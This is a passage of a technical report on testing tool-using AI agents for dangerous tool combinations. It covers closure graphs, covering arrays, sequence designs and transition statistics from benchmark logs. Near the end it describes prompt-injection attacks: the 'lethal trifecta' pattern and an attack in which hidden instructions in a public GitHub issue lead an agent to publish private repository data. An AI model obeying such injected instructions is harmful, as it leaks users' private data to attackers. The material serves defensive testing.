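| {u₂} | No, u₁ is missing | {u₂} | Yes |
| {u₁, u₂} | Yes | {u₁, u₂, f} | No |

Two sets of tools that are each safe on their own can be unsafe when combined. A company that reviews each tool separately and then approves any combination of approved tools has no guarantee that those combinations are safe.

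In an ordinary graph of the kind Spera describes, two safe sets can't combine into a dangerous one. Each arrow needs only one starting point, so anything reachable from both sets together is reachable from at least one of them alone. A reviewer who uses this kind of graph will therefore never find a dangerous combination of safe sets. This result does not apply to every graph of tools. If an arrow from read_file to http_request means that data can flow from one to the other, a search for paths from private data to outside servers can find the dangerous combination of these two tools.

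Spera also measured how often ordinary tasks have such joint dependencies, in which a step needs two or more earlier capabilities together. They appeared in 42.6% of 900 trajectories from two public benchmarks (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%), with rates of 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and people checked a tenth of the sample. A replication on two more benchmarks is pending.

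A joint dependency can be harmless. For example, emailing Dana a comparison of two budgets requires both budgets. The 42.6% figure is therefore not the share of trajectories that were dangerous. But if it is roughly right, forbidding all joint dependencies would block a large share of normal work. Developers have to decide which combinations are dangerous, a question for a later section.

Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Security researchers have studied for decades how a user can combine permissions to gain access that no single permission gives, and the closure comes from standard logic. The paper's contribution is applying this mathematics to AI agents. Spera works at Minerva CQ and reports a provisional patent on the methods, which gives him a commercial interest in their use.

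Some of the paper's other theorems are wrong. One is that adding a capability to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. In the three-node example, adding u₁ to an empty set gains one item, but adding it to {u₂} gains two, u₁ and f. Another is that it is computationally hard to check whether an unsafe set is *minimal*, meaning that it becomes safe if any one capability is removed. This check takes only one closure for the whole set and one for each set with a single capability left out. Writing down the right rules is harder than checking the sets, since a computer could quickly check all 4,096 sets that can be formed from twelve tools.

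The model also leaves out the order of calls. Firing a rule can only add to the set, so the model cannot represent the loss of the contract, which happened because the assistant deleted the original and then cleared out the archive. For failures like this, a tester needs to know which call came first as well as which tools the agent had.

The central proof still stands, but it does not show that testing is hopeless. A single test that uses u₁ and u₂ together, and checks for f, finds the failure in the example. Things get harder when a failure needs more capabilities. Suppose run_code accepts only the path of a script, and take these two rules:

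1. {fetch_page, write_file} → {outsider's script on disk}
2. {outsider's script on disk, run_code} → {outsider's code runs}

When the closure starts from all three tools, the first round adds the script and the second adds the running code, which is the forbidden outcome. The closure of any two tools does not include that outcome. With fetch_page and write_file, the script reaches the disk but nothing runs it, and with either of the other pairs, neither rule applies. A tester who tried all three pairs, each from a clean disk, would see all three tests pass.

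In general, a failure that depends on k capabilities shows up only in a test that combines all k, and the office assistant has far more sets of three or four tools than pairs.

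## How far can covering designs reduce the number of tests?

One run of an agent can test many pairs of tools. If the office assistant calls six different tools in a row, the run contains five transitions and 15 ordered pairs in which one tool comes somewhere before another. *Combinatorial testing* uses this by choosing a small set of tests that together contain every combination of a given size. Testers first used it for settings and inputs, where order doesn't matter, and later extended it to sequences.

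### Covering every pair of settings

Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give a small example. A program has to work on two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. That makes eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of settings:

| Test | Processor | Operating system | Protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
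| 1 | Intel | Windows | IPv4 |
| 2 | Intel | Linux | IPv6 |
| 3 | AMD | Windows | IPv6 |
| 4 | AMD | Linux | IPv4 |

Any two columns of this table contain all four possible combinations of their values. Test 3 would reveal a bug that needs Windows and IPv6 together, but none of the tests would reveal one that needs Linux, AMD and IPv6 together.

The table is a *covering array*, with one column for each factor and one row for each test. In an array of strength t, every combination of values for any t columns appears in at least one row. This property is *t-way coverage*, or pairwise coverage when t = 2.

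The savings are larger when there are more factors. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* covers all pairs of components across 72 possible computer platforms with 10 tests, and all three-way combinations of ten on/off settings with 13 tests instead of 1,024. For n factors with v values each, the number of tests at strength t grows in proportion to vᵗ log n. Extra factors therefore add few tests, while extra values or a higher strength add many.

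For an agent, a covering array can vary the circumstances of one chain. Take search_files, read_file, send_email and suppose the tester varies five things: how many files match the search, what the file contains, who receives the email, whether the assistant asks for confirmation, and which model runs it. With three values for each of the first three and two for the others, there are 108 combinations. These nine tests cover every pair:

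| Test | Matching files | File's text | Recipient | Confirmation | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | one | ordinary | colleague | on | A |
| 2 | one | empty | client | off | A |
| 3 | one | very long | mailing list | off | B |
| 4 | none | ordinary | client | off | B |
| 5 | none | empty | mailing list | on | B |
| 6 | none | very long | colleague | off | A |
| 7 | many | ordinary | mailing list | off | A |
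| 8 | many | empty | colleague | off | B |
| 9 | many | very long | client | on | B |

In tests 4 to 6 of this array, the search finds nothing, so the agent never opens the file. Each of these tests contains a pair of file text and recipient that appears in no other test, such as a very long file and a colleague, so the tester would wrongly count three pairs as tested. Testers call this *masking*. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Mercan and Yilmaz, 2016) describes the same problem with invalid tests, which prevent valid combinations from being tested. The tester can fix this array by changing "none" to "one" in tests 4 to 6 and adding three tests without a match, one for each recipient. That makes 12 tests, still far fewer than 108.

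### How many factors a fault involves

Pairwise testing works well only if most faults depend on one or two factors. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, used bug reports for the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server to count the conditions needed to trigger each fault. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, added error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with an earlier study of medical device recalls. The table shows the share of faults that a given number of factors, or fewer, could trigger. Its NASA percentages come from a later NIST tutorial.

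| System | Reports | One factor | Up to two | Up to three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mozilla browser | 194 | 28.6% | 76.1% | 95.0% |
| Apache server | 171 | 41.7% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| NASA data system | 329 | 67% | 93% | 98% |
| Medical devices | 109 | 66% | 97% | 99% |

No fault in these four sets needed more than six factors to trigger it. NIST summarises the pattern as the *interaction rule*: one or two factors cause most failures, and interactions of three or more cause progressively fewer.

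Pairwise tests would still have missed about a quarter of the browser faults and 30% of the server faults. Results also vary within a single system. Kuhn and Reilly cite a study of planning software for a NASA spacecraft in which pairwise tests found 88% of one class of bugs but only half of the bugs in the engine interface. In *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, NIST currently advises testing all four-way to six-way combinations, though this does not guarantee finding every defect.

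These percentages cover only the faults that people found and reported. A fault that needs six conditions at once is hard to trigger by chance, so the reports may contain too few of them, as Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge. They also note that the number of conditions may be overstated for some server faults, because reporters often listed a whole set of configuration settings, some of which may have been irrelevant. The medical figures come from the 109 recalls, out of 342, that gave enough detail to count the conditions. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies behind the rule, one of which used errors that researchers had planted, and calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

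Kuhn and Reilly wrote that the method would not be effective for most software that depends on sequences of events, because the method relies on packing many combinations into each test. In the 2004 paper, this became "may not be as effective". To use the method on sequences, testers needed a design that packs many orders into each test.

### Covering every order

*Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon et al., 2012) proposes a covering design called the *sequence covering array*. Each row is a test that contains every event exactly once. In an array of strength t, every possible order of any t events appears in at least one row, possibly with other events between them.

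Allowing other events in between was a deliberate choice. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* says that in the failure reports NIST reviewed, failure generally depended on whether one event had already happened, not on whether it had happened immediately before. Carriers in agents work the same way, since a saved script still runs if unrelated calls come in between.

For pairs, two tests are enough. List all twelve tools in any order, then reverse the list:

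1. web_search, fetch_page, read_email, search_files, read_file, query_database, write_file, delete_file, send_email, post_message, http_request, run_code
2. run_code, http_request, post_message, send_email, delete_file, write_file, query_database, read_file, search_files, read_email, fetch_page, web_search

Any two tools appear in one order in the first list and in the opposite order in the second, so these tests cover all 132 ordered pairs of distinct tools. No test calls the same tool twice, so they can't reveal the duplicate email to Dana.

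Three-way orders take more tests. With four events, a, b, c and d, there are 24 ordered triples, and Kuhn and colleagues cover them with six tests: adbc, bacd, bdca, cabd, cdba and dacb. Each test contains four triples, and no triple appears twice. *Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture* (Gentle, Horsley and Wanless, 2024) reports that tests can cover each triple exactly once only when there are at most four events, so with more events some triples have to repeat.

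| Events | Tests for all three-way orders | Tests for all four-way orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14 | 72 |
| 11 | 14 | 78 |
| 12 | 16 | 86 |
| 50 | 34 | 214 |

For 12 tools, 16 tests of 12 calls each cover all 1,320 ordered sequences of three different tools. Even with 50 tools, 34 tests would be enough, although each would be 50 calls long.

A simple algorithm produced these arrays. It generates many random orderings, keeps the one that covers the most new triples, and adds its reverse as the next test. The reverse always covers as many new triples as the original. It repeats this until every triple is covered. NIST says others have since found improvements.

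The smallest three-way array for twelve tools has at least seven tests and no more than 16. The lower limit follows from whether each of the other eleven tools comes before or after read_file in each test. Across the tests, any two of those tools must show all four combinations of "before" and "after", so their positions form a pairwise covering array with eleven two-valued columns. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact minimum number of tests for such arrays. Six tests can handle at most 10 columns and seven tests at most 15, so eleven columns need seven tests.

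Kuhn and colleagues developed the design for a real system, a laptop that had to work with five connected devices. People carried out each test's eight steps by hand, and about 7,000 valid orders were worth distinguishing. The team left out the boot step and started from a three-way array of 12 tests for the other seven. The tests found several errors that the order of any two steps couldn't explain, so testing one order and its reverse might have missed them. The paper omits the details because of confidentiality rules, and it doesn't report how many errors there were or what other methods would have found.

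### When one call must directly follow another

Some failures do depend on the call immediately before. For example, a mail service might reject a second message that arrives right after the first but accept it a minute later. To find such failures, a tester needs to test every transition, including a tool followed by itself, and the assistant has 144 of these.

A *de Bruijn sequence* contains every possible run of k symbols exactly once, if the end joins up with the beginning. For three tools, A, B and C, and runs of two, one such sequence is

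A A B A C B B C C

The sequence AABACBBCC contains all nine pairs (AA, AB, BA, AC, CB, BB, BC, CC and CA), counting the step from the last C back to the first A. Such a sequence can be constructed from a diagram with a point for each tool and an arrow for each transition. Every point has as many arrows coming in as going out, so there is a closed route that uses every arrow once. The points along this route, in order, give the sequence. With twelve tools, the sequence has 144 calls.

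A single test of 144 calls isn't practical, but a tester can cut the cycle into shorter ones. Each test then has to begin with the last call of the previous one, so that the transition between them isn't lost. A test of six calls contains five transitions, and 144/5 = 28.8, so all pairs take at least 29 tests. For triples the cycle has 1,728 calls, a six-call test contains four triples, and 1,728/4 = 432. In general, covering every run of k calls from n tools with tests of L calls takes at least

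nᵏ / (L − k + 1)

tests, rounded up.

Covering designs help much less when calls must be adjacent. A test of twelve calls can contain 220 ordered triples, but only ten of them are adjacent.

| What the tests must contain | Number to cover | Tests of twelve calls | Tests of six calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two different tools in each order | 132 | 2 | at least 9 |
| Three different tools in each order | 1,320 | 16 | at least 66 |
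| Every adjacent pair, with repeats | 144 | 14 | 29 |
| Every adjacent triple, with repeats | 1,728 | 173 | 432 |

Shortening the tests also removes most of the sequence covering array's advantage, because a test of six calls contains only 20 ordered triples. Covering all adjacent chains of four calls would take 6,912 tests of six calls, more than most testers could run.

Some failures depend on both the order of events and their input values. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) discusses coverage measures for value combinations that occur in order across several tests, with versions for adjacent and non-adjacent combinations.

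### Impossible orders

Not every order is possible. On the shopping cart server from earlier, add_item requires the identifier from create_basket. A list of tools with create_basket before add_item works, but its reverse fails at add_item. If the tester drops the reversed list, all the other pairs in it go untested too.

The solution is to place the two tools next to each other in the list and swap them back in the reverse. Swapping two neighbours changes only that pair's order, so the tests still cover every possible order of each pair. In the laptop example, the software couldn't run a scan before the user opened the application, which made six of the 12 generated tests invalid. Kuhn and colleagues fixed two of them by swapping the steps, which were adjacent, and replaced each of the other four with several valid variations.

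Such repairs get harder with more constraints. Serra and colleagues point out that finding the smallest pairwise array for on/off settings is easy without constraints but becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method stays fast as the number of settings grows. In practice, a tester can accept an array slightly larger than the smallest possible. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 36 configurations, two of them invalid, in which nine tests cover all the valid pairs.

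Covering adjacent calls takes far fewer tests when constraints limit which tools can follow each other. Suppose, as before, that only three tools make sense after any given call. The assistant then has 36 transitions instead of 144, and eight tests of six calls might cover them. The 108 remaining triples would take at least 27 tests instead of 432. The real numbers could be somewhat higher, because tests have to repeat some transitions if some tools have more transitions coming in than going out.

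With agents, the tester also has to distinguish orders that can't happen from orders that only look senseless. An agent may well try to read a file it has just deleted, and what it does after the error can matter. It might report the problem, or pick a similar file and carry on. So a tester may want to keep a few of these senseless-looking orders as separate tests.

### Describing the sequences that matter

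Covering all orders of t tools treats every tool alike. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (Elyasaf, Farchi and colleagues, 2022) lets testers specify which sequences they care about. They describe each kind of sequence with an *automaton*, a simple machine that moves between a few states as it reads a sequence step by step, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in a designated state. Each automaton stands for a set of tests that the tester expects to pass or fail together. A test suite meets the criterion if it includes at least one test from every set that is possible on the system.

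For example, an automaton that tracks the lost contract has four states: original only, original and copy, copy only, and nothing left. Writing the copy moves it from the first state to the second, deleting the original moves it to the third, and deleting the copy moves it to the fourth. Reading an email leaves the state unchanged. Requiring one test that reaches the last state therefore puts the archiving and the cleanup in the same run, whatever calls come between them.

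In one of Elyasaf and colleagues' examples, each kind of "send" event must come before each kind of "receive" event in at least one test. A similar requirement works for the assistant, which has six read-only tools and six others. If the tester only cares about reading before acting, there are 36 ordered pairs to cover instead of 132. Four tests of six calls are enough. The tester can split each group into two halves of three and run one test for each pairing of a read-only half with a half of the others, calling the read-only tools first.

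If one test from a set passes, the others could still fail. The tester may have been wrong to treat them as equivalent, or something outside the tester's control, such as the state of the disk, may differ between runs. Elyasaf and colleagues therefore give each set a probability of revealing a bug and update it after each test, which helps the tester choose between returning to a set that seems likely to reveal a bug and trying a new one.

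A tester can also combine several kinds of requirement. Mercan and Yilmaz express combinations of values and orders of states as constraints and have a solver fit as many as possible into each test. In their example, choosing the sequences before the values misses some value combinations because no chosen sequence passes through the necessary states. They concede that a general method like this may produce more tests than a specialised one.

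### What changes with an agent

All these designs assume that the tester decides the sequence. With an agent, the model decides it and may skip or replace a planned call, so the tester has to measure coverage from the traces instead of the plan. If the agent stops after six calls of a twelve-call test, the run has covered 15 ordered pairs instead of 66. A later section discusses how to make an agent follow a sequence.

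Long tests also make failures harder to explain. A failed run of 12 calls leaves 11 transitions and 66 ordered pairs as possible causes. With conventional software, the tester could rerun parts of the sequence to narrow these down, but a model may behave differently when the earlier calls are missing from its history. The history also grows with each call, and its length alone may cause the failure. I think this is a good reason to prefer tests of about six calls, even though the designs are most efficient with long ones.

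Another assumption is that a combination works if it has passed once. Suppose one order of two tools makes the agent fail in 10% of runs. The list and its reverse contain that order only once, so they would miss the failure 90% of the time. The three-way array contains it eight times, because its 16 tests form eight reversed pairs and the order appears in exactly one test of each pair. If those eight runs are independent, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%. Each order of three tools appears fewer than three times on average, so the array gives much weaker evidence about those orders.

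The factors are also harder to list for an agent. Kuhn and Reilly say that combinatorial testing gives strong assurance only if testers can enumerate the relevant conditions from a specification. They found this difficult for the browser, where nearly every condition in the bug reports was unique. Much of what affects an agent is the wording of requests, emails and web pages, and no specification lists every possible wording. A tester can try ordinary, empty and very long inputs and still miss a phrase that misleads the model.

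NIST also warns that generating 1,000 tests helps little if nobody can say what the right result is for each one. Deciding the right result is especially hard for an artificial sequence of all twelve tools, because no user has asked for it and there is no obvious measure of success.

The interaction rule also does not apply to attackers. It describes faults found during development and use, where a failure that needs five conditions is rare partly because those conditions seldom occur together by accident. An attacker can create them on purpose and keep trying until the attack works. One of the six studies on Kuhn's list concerns network security, but its faults also occurred naturally.

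The six studies covered medical devices, a browser, a server, a NASA database, network security and an aircraft collision-avoidance module, but no AI agents. Qin and colleagues note that researchers have recently used combinatorial testing to assess language models, but this doesn't establish how many factors an agent's failures involve. Until someone measures that number, the percentages from the NIST studies are at best a rough guide to how many of an agent's failures pairwise or three-way tests would catch. A researcher could measure it by taking recorded failures and removing calls and conditions one at a time until each failure disappears. Each removal would need many runs, because an agent that fails only some of the time can pass by chance.

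## Which chains do agents run most often?

Covering designs treat every order of tools as equally important, but agents run some chains every day and others almost never. If the office assistant opens a file after most searches and hardly ever deletes one after searching the web, a tester may want to test the first chain more thoroughly. A tester can find the common chains by counting how often each one appears in a log of past sessions.

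### Counting transitions

Suppose a log contains 100 sessions in which the assistant used only four of its twelve tools:

| Chain | Sessions |
| --- | --- |
| search_files, read_file, send_email | 50 |
| search_files, read_file, write_file | 25 |
| search_files, search_files, read_file, send_email | 10 |
| read_file, write_file, send_email | 10 |
| search_files, read_file six times, write_file | 5 |

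The assistant called read_file 125 times in these sessions. The next call was read_file again 25 times (20%), write_file 40 times (32%) and send_email 60 times (48%). Calculating these percentages for every tool gives a *transition matrix*, in which each row shows how often each tool follows a given one. This matrix also has a row for the start of a session and a column for its end.

| After | search_files | read_file | write_file | send_email | End | Count |
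| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| search_files | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| read_file | 0 | 20% | 32% | 48% | 0 | 125 |
| write_file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 75% | 40 |
| send_email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 70 |

Multiplying the shares along a chain gives an estimate of how often it occurs. For search_files, read_file, send_email, that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.48 × 1 ≈ 39% of sessions, but the chain occurs in 50% of sessions in the log. The estimate is too low because each share in the matrix is based only on the last call. The same method gives 6.5% for search_files, read_file, write_file, send_email, which never occurs in the log. A tester might still want to try that chain, since the assistant takes each of its steps, but shouldn't count it as common.

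A zero in the matrix doesn't mean that a transition is impossible either. No call followed any of the 70 emails, but if the assistant made another call after 4% of emails, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 70.

### Longer chains and shares of sessions

Counting longer sequences directly is more accurate. In this log, the chain search_files, read_file, send_email appears in 60 sessions, including the ten that began with an extra search. The huge number of possible chains doesn't make counting impractical, because the log contains only chains the agent ran. Twelve tools allow 1,728 triples, but these 100 sessions contain only 135, many of them identical.

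A few very long sessions can distort raw counts. The log has 25 transitions from read_file to read_file, all from five sessions, and only 10 from write_file to send_email, each from a different session. Counting each chain once per session and ranking it by the share of sessions that contain it corrects for this.

Transition counts also leave out links between calls that aren't consecutive. In this log, the assistant never calls write_file directly after search_files, but in 30 sessions it calls write_file at some point after a search. A carrier can connect two calls with others in between, so the tester should count such pairs too.

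Abuzakuk and colleagues describe a way to find routine chains without fixing their length in advance. They merge the recorded sessions into a graph that branches wherever sessions diverge, and count how many sessions take each branch. Starting from a well-used branch, they extend the chain as long as more than half of the sessions that reach its last step continue with the same next step. In the example, 90 of the 100 sessions begin with search_files, 80 of those 90 continue with read_file, and 50 of those 80 continue with send_email, so the method returns the chain of those three calls.

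Before looking for chains, someone who knows the tools has to decide which histories are equivalent, such as those that differ only in the order of two read-only calls. In AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday applications, at least 14.3% of tasks had followed an equivalent path after five steps. Abuzakuk and colleagues look for routine chains to bundle them into single tools, but the same chains are useful for choosing tests.

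### Operational profiles and usage models

Testers of ordinary software have measured usage for decades. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) recommends quantifying how people will use a system and dividing development effort accordingly. If a team then has to stop testing early, it has already given the most attention to the functions that people use most. Slides by Musa (1999) define an *operational profile* as the complete set of a system's functions with the probability of each. In the slides' example, 18% of operations are answered voice calls to customers without a pager, 17% are unanswered ones, and 15% are fax calls.

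A profile of this kind leaves out the order of operations. *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Whittaker and Thomason, 1994) includes the order by modelling a program's use as a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current state. To build such a *usage model*, testers identify the states of use, then the allowed transitions between them, then the probability of each transition (National Academies, *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition*, 1999).

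The matrix above is a small usage model. To generate a test from it, a tester picks a first call at random, weighted by the percentages in the "Start" row, then picks the next call from that tool's row in the same way, and continues until the pick is "End". Repeating this produces common chains often and rare ones occasionally.

Whittaker and Thomason point out that testers can also use the mathematics of Markov chains to analyse test sequences before generating any. For example, in the model, 40% of sessions write a file and a quarter of those go on to send an email. The chain write_file, send_email should therefore appear in 10% of generated tests, and a set of 20 tests would miss it about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

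With an agent, the frequencies depend on what users request and which calls the model chooses in response. Recording both the requests and the calls helps testers check whether the matrix changed from one month to the next because users asked for different things or because the agent handled the same requests differently.

### How predictable is the next call?

A matrix is most useful for choosing tests if a few transitions account for most of the calls. One way to measure this is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about the next call:

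H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next call, and the result is in bits. An entropy of H bits is the uncertainty of choosing among 2ᴴ equally likely calls. After read_file in the example, the probabilities are 0.20, 0.32 and 0.48, which gives 1.5 bits, equivalent to about 2.8 equally likely calls.

*AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2026) measured how well earlier calls predict the next one for an agent in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments. Across 322 trajectories with 6,014 calls, the uncertainty about the next call was 3.50 bits with no information about earlier calls, 2.52 bits given the last call, and 1.93 bits given the last two. This is equivalent to about 11, 6 and 4 equally likely choices. Some transitions were very regular. For example, after the agent moved to a new place, its next call was to look around in 88.7% of cases.

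The last figure is probably too low, because the data are sparse. If a pair of calls occurs only once in the log, the call after it looks perfectly predictable. Taking one more earlier call into account required estimating about 3,900 more probabilities from about 6,000 calls (Jia and Li's significance test for this second step has 3,914 degrees of freedom).

The test gives a rough estimate of this effect. If the second-to-last call carried no information, the test statistic would average about 3,914, and the actual value was 5,437. Chance could therefore explain about 70% of the drop from 2.52 to 1.93 bits, which would leave about five choices instead of four. This approximation is also unreliable with sparse data, but the first drop is much less likely to be due to chance, which would account for only 361 of a statistic of 9,391.

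Jia and Li also analysed 15,980 trajectories from ToolBench, a benchmark with thousands of real online APIs, after removing repeated calls to the same tool. Given the last call, the uncertainty about the next one was 3.62 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 12 equally likely tools. That is 66% less than the 10.64 bits for 1,595 equally likely tools. Unlike the ScienceWorld analysis, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the last call from the overall popularity of some tools.

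A log can also show where a call's arguments come from. In ScienceWorld, when the "use" action took its target from an earlier call, the target came from one particular argument of the "move" action 44.8% of the time. These counts help a tester find common direct dependencies, which a transition matrix doesn't show.

### How few pairs occur

*SkillGraph* (Liu and Li, 2026) builds a graph from 49,831 successful ToolBench trajectories. The graph has a point for each of the 4,988 tools in those trajectories and 39,034 arrows from one tool to the next, an average of 7.8 next tools per tool. There are about 24.9 million ordered pairs of different tools, so only 0.16% of the possible arrows occur.

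An arrow between two tools doesn't always mean that the agent called one right after the other. Liu and Li removed repeated calls to a tool from each trajectory before looking for consecutive pairs. If the office assistant ran search_files, read_file, search_files, send_email, their method would drop the second search and draw an arrow from read_file to send_email, although the email followed a search. It would also miss the transition from read_file back to search_files. The graph excludes arrows from a tool to itself. Liu and Li don't claim that every arrow represents data passing between tools.

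Even with almost 50,000 trajectories, the counts for individual tools can be small. In one of Liu and Li's examples, a tool that lists supported currencies leads to one that converts them in 78% of cases, but there are only 23 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 90%.

Most transitions also stay within groups of related tools. Liu and Li found 216 such groups, and on average 78% of the tools in a group belonged to the same category of API. So a tester who chooses chains by these counts would mostly combine related tools. The calendar and Git attacks described earlier, however, each combined two separate servers.

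The pattern may partly come from how ToolBench was made. Researchers selected small sets of APIs and had a language model write requests that would use them, so the requests reflect the combinations that model tended to produce, not what users ask for. This probably also makes the next call easier to predict than it would be with real users' requests.

### Differences between models

Mateega, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IDE-Bench*, provide transition data from agents working on software. They gave 15 models 80 programming tasks, with five attempts at each and 17 tools. These were the most common transitions across all models:

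| Transition | Count |
| --- | --- |
| run a command → run a command | 21,173 |
| read a file → edit a file | 16,847 |
| edit a file → read a file | 16,464 |
| list a folder → list a folder | 15,880 |
| read a file → read a file | 14,981 |

Three of the five repeat the same tool, and SkillGraph leaves out such repeats by design. The agents followed a code search with another code search 81.5% of the time. After an edit, they went back to reading 55.9% of the time and ran a command only 8.0% of the time, though a tester might have expected them to usually run the program straight after changing it.

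These averages combine models that behave very differently. Llama 4 Maverick made 3.1 calls on average before its first edit, while GPT 5.2 made 11. The ratio of reading to editing ranged from 1.7 for Gemini 3 Pro to 5.3 for Grok Code Fast 1. Claude Opus 4.5 also went through the agent loop about six times as often per run as Grok Code Fast 1, so it has far more weight in the combined matrix. Anyone testing an agent that runs on a single model should use a matrix for that model alone.

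In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the calls a task requires from those a model adds by choice. They ran 18 models on customer service tasks and classed a tool as mandatory for a task if every model that succeeded had called it, and as optional if only some of them had. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 first looked the customer up by email address, while GPT-5 went straight to a search by name and postcode. All three completed the task.

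When both models in a pair succeeded, Kimi-K2 and Claude agreed on 66% of the choices about optional tools, but GPT-5 and Claude agreed on only 20%. Yang and colleagues also report that, on a broader measure, models from the same company behaved 5.9 percentage points more alike than models from different companies, but this is based on only three pairs of models.

Retraining can also change these habits. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 200 recorded Claude trajectories. Its similarity to Claude on the same broader measure rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to an unrelated model fell slightly. This suggests that an upgrade could change which chains are common, although the experiment didn't compare successive versions of a commercial model. A tester can check by running a saved set of typical requests on both versions and comparing the two matrices. Chains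 of mandatory tools should mostly remain, but those with optional tools may need to be ranked again.

### Suggesting tools from past transitions

*Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) tested whether using past transitions to guide an agent's next tool choice helps the agent. It tested two methods on nine models and two benchmarks, which gave 18 comparisons for each method. ToolNet showed the agent only the tools that had followed its last call in past successful runs, and agents did significantly worse with it in 12 comparisons. H-EPM kept all tools available and suggested two likely ones at each step. Agents did significantly better with it in only four comparisons.

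Even where H-EPM helped, its suggestions contributed little. With one model, the average score rose from 0.545 to 0.603, but it still reached 0.602 when the researchers removed only the suggestions. They attribute most of the gain to the agent making more tool calls. Correct suggestions would have helped, since the score rose to 0.682 when the researchers always supplied the right next tool. But in the turns that determined whether H-EPM rescued a failing run, the suggestion was right only 30% of the time.

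Jia and Li report better results from a similar idea. Their system makes some calls based on past patterns without consulting the model, which cut model queries by roughly 15% to 25%, mostly with little change in how far agents got with their tasks. But it could do this for at most 30% of an agent's calls and never twice in a row. The two studies are compatible if past transitions predict routine steps well but often mispredict the step that decides the outcome.

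Neither study evaluated transition counts as a way to choose tests. A tester only needs to know which chains are common overall, and the counts can be accurate for that even if they are a poor guide to what the agent should do next in a particular session. However, the ToolNet result is a reason not to test only transitions that have already occurred. If agents do worse when limited to those, some tasks probably need transitions that the log doesn't contain.

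### What the logs leave out

Logs of successful runs leave out the chains that fail. Liu and Li kept only trajectories in which the agent completed its task. In IDE-Bench, 53.8% of runs failed, and in 63% of those the agent had read fewer than three files before its first edit. Testers looking for failures need these runs most, so it makes sense to log every session and record whether it succeeded. Some harmful sessions will still look successful, such as the one in which the assistant archived the contract and later cleared out the archive, because the assistant did everything the user asked.

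New tools have no history. ToolBench has about 16,000 tools, and more than two thirds of them never appear in SkillGraph's successful trajectories. When someone connects the calendar server to the office assistant, all 52 new pairs start with a count of zero. Running the assistant on typical calendar requests would give the tester initial counts, but these would depend on how well the tester guessed what users will ask.

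The counts from all these studies also come from benchmark tasks, so a team needs traces from its own users to learn which chains are common in its company. A later section discusses how much weight to give frequency when allocating a limited number of tests.

Frequency also doesn't measure how much damage a chain can do. An agent might never read a social media post and then email a private file to a stranger until someone plants a post with instructions to do so.

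## Which combinations of capabilities make a chain dangerous?

The office assistant's log may contain no session where it read a stranger's web page, opened a private file and emailed the contents away. A tester can find that chain without a log by giving each tool *capability labels*, such as "can read private data", and looking for dangerous combinations of labels. With three labels and twelve tools, this takes 36 yes-or-no decisions, while judging every chain of three calls takes 1,728. When someone connects a new tool, the tester only has to label that tool.

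### The lethal trifecta and related rules

The best-known pattern comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent these three capabilities together:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

If an agent can access private data, read strangers' pages, and send email, a prompt injection in one of those pages can make it collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of these three capabilities prevents this theft. For example, an agent that reads strangers' pages and sends email can't leak private data if it has no access to any.

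Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such attacks on their products by closing the outbound channel. Users who combine tools from several vendors don't get that protection, because no single vendor controls the combination.

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, looks for the same pattern with *toxic flow analysis*, which builds a graph of possible tool sequences and records properties of each tool, such as how far to trust its output, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then scores the sequences that would violate security. In April 2026, Thoughtworks still rated the method "Assess", its category for techniques worth exploring (*Toxic flow analysis for AI*, 2026).

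Invariant Labs used its analyser to find an attack on users of GitHub's MCP server. An outsider opens an issue in a user's public repository and hides instructions in it. When the user asks an agent to look at the open issues, the agent reads the instructions, fetches data from a private repository and publishes it in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read. Invariant Labs calls this a toxic agent flow, and in this case one server supplies all three capabilities.

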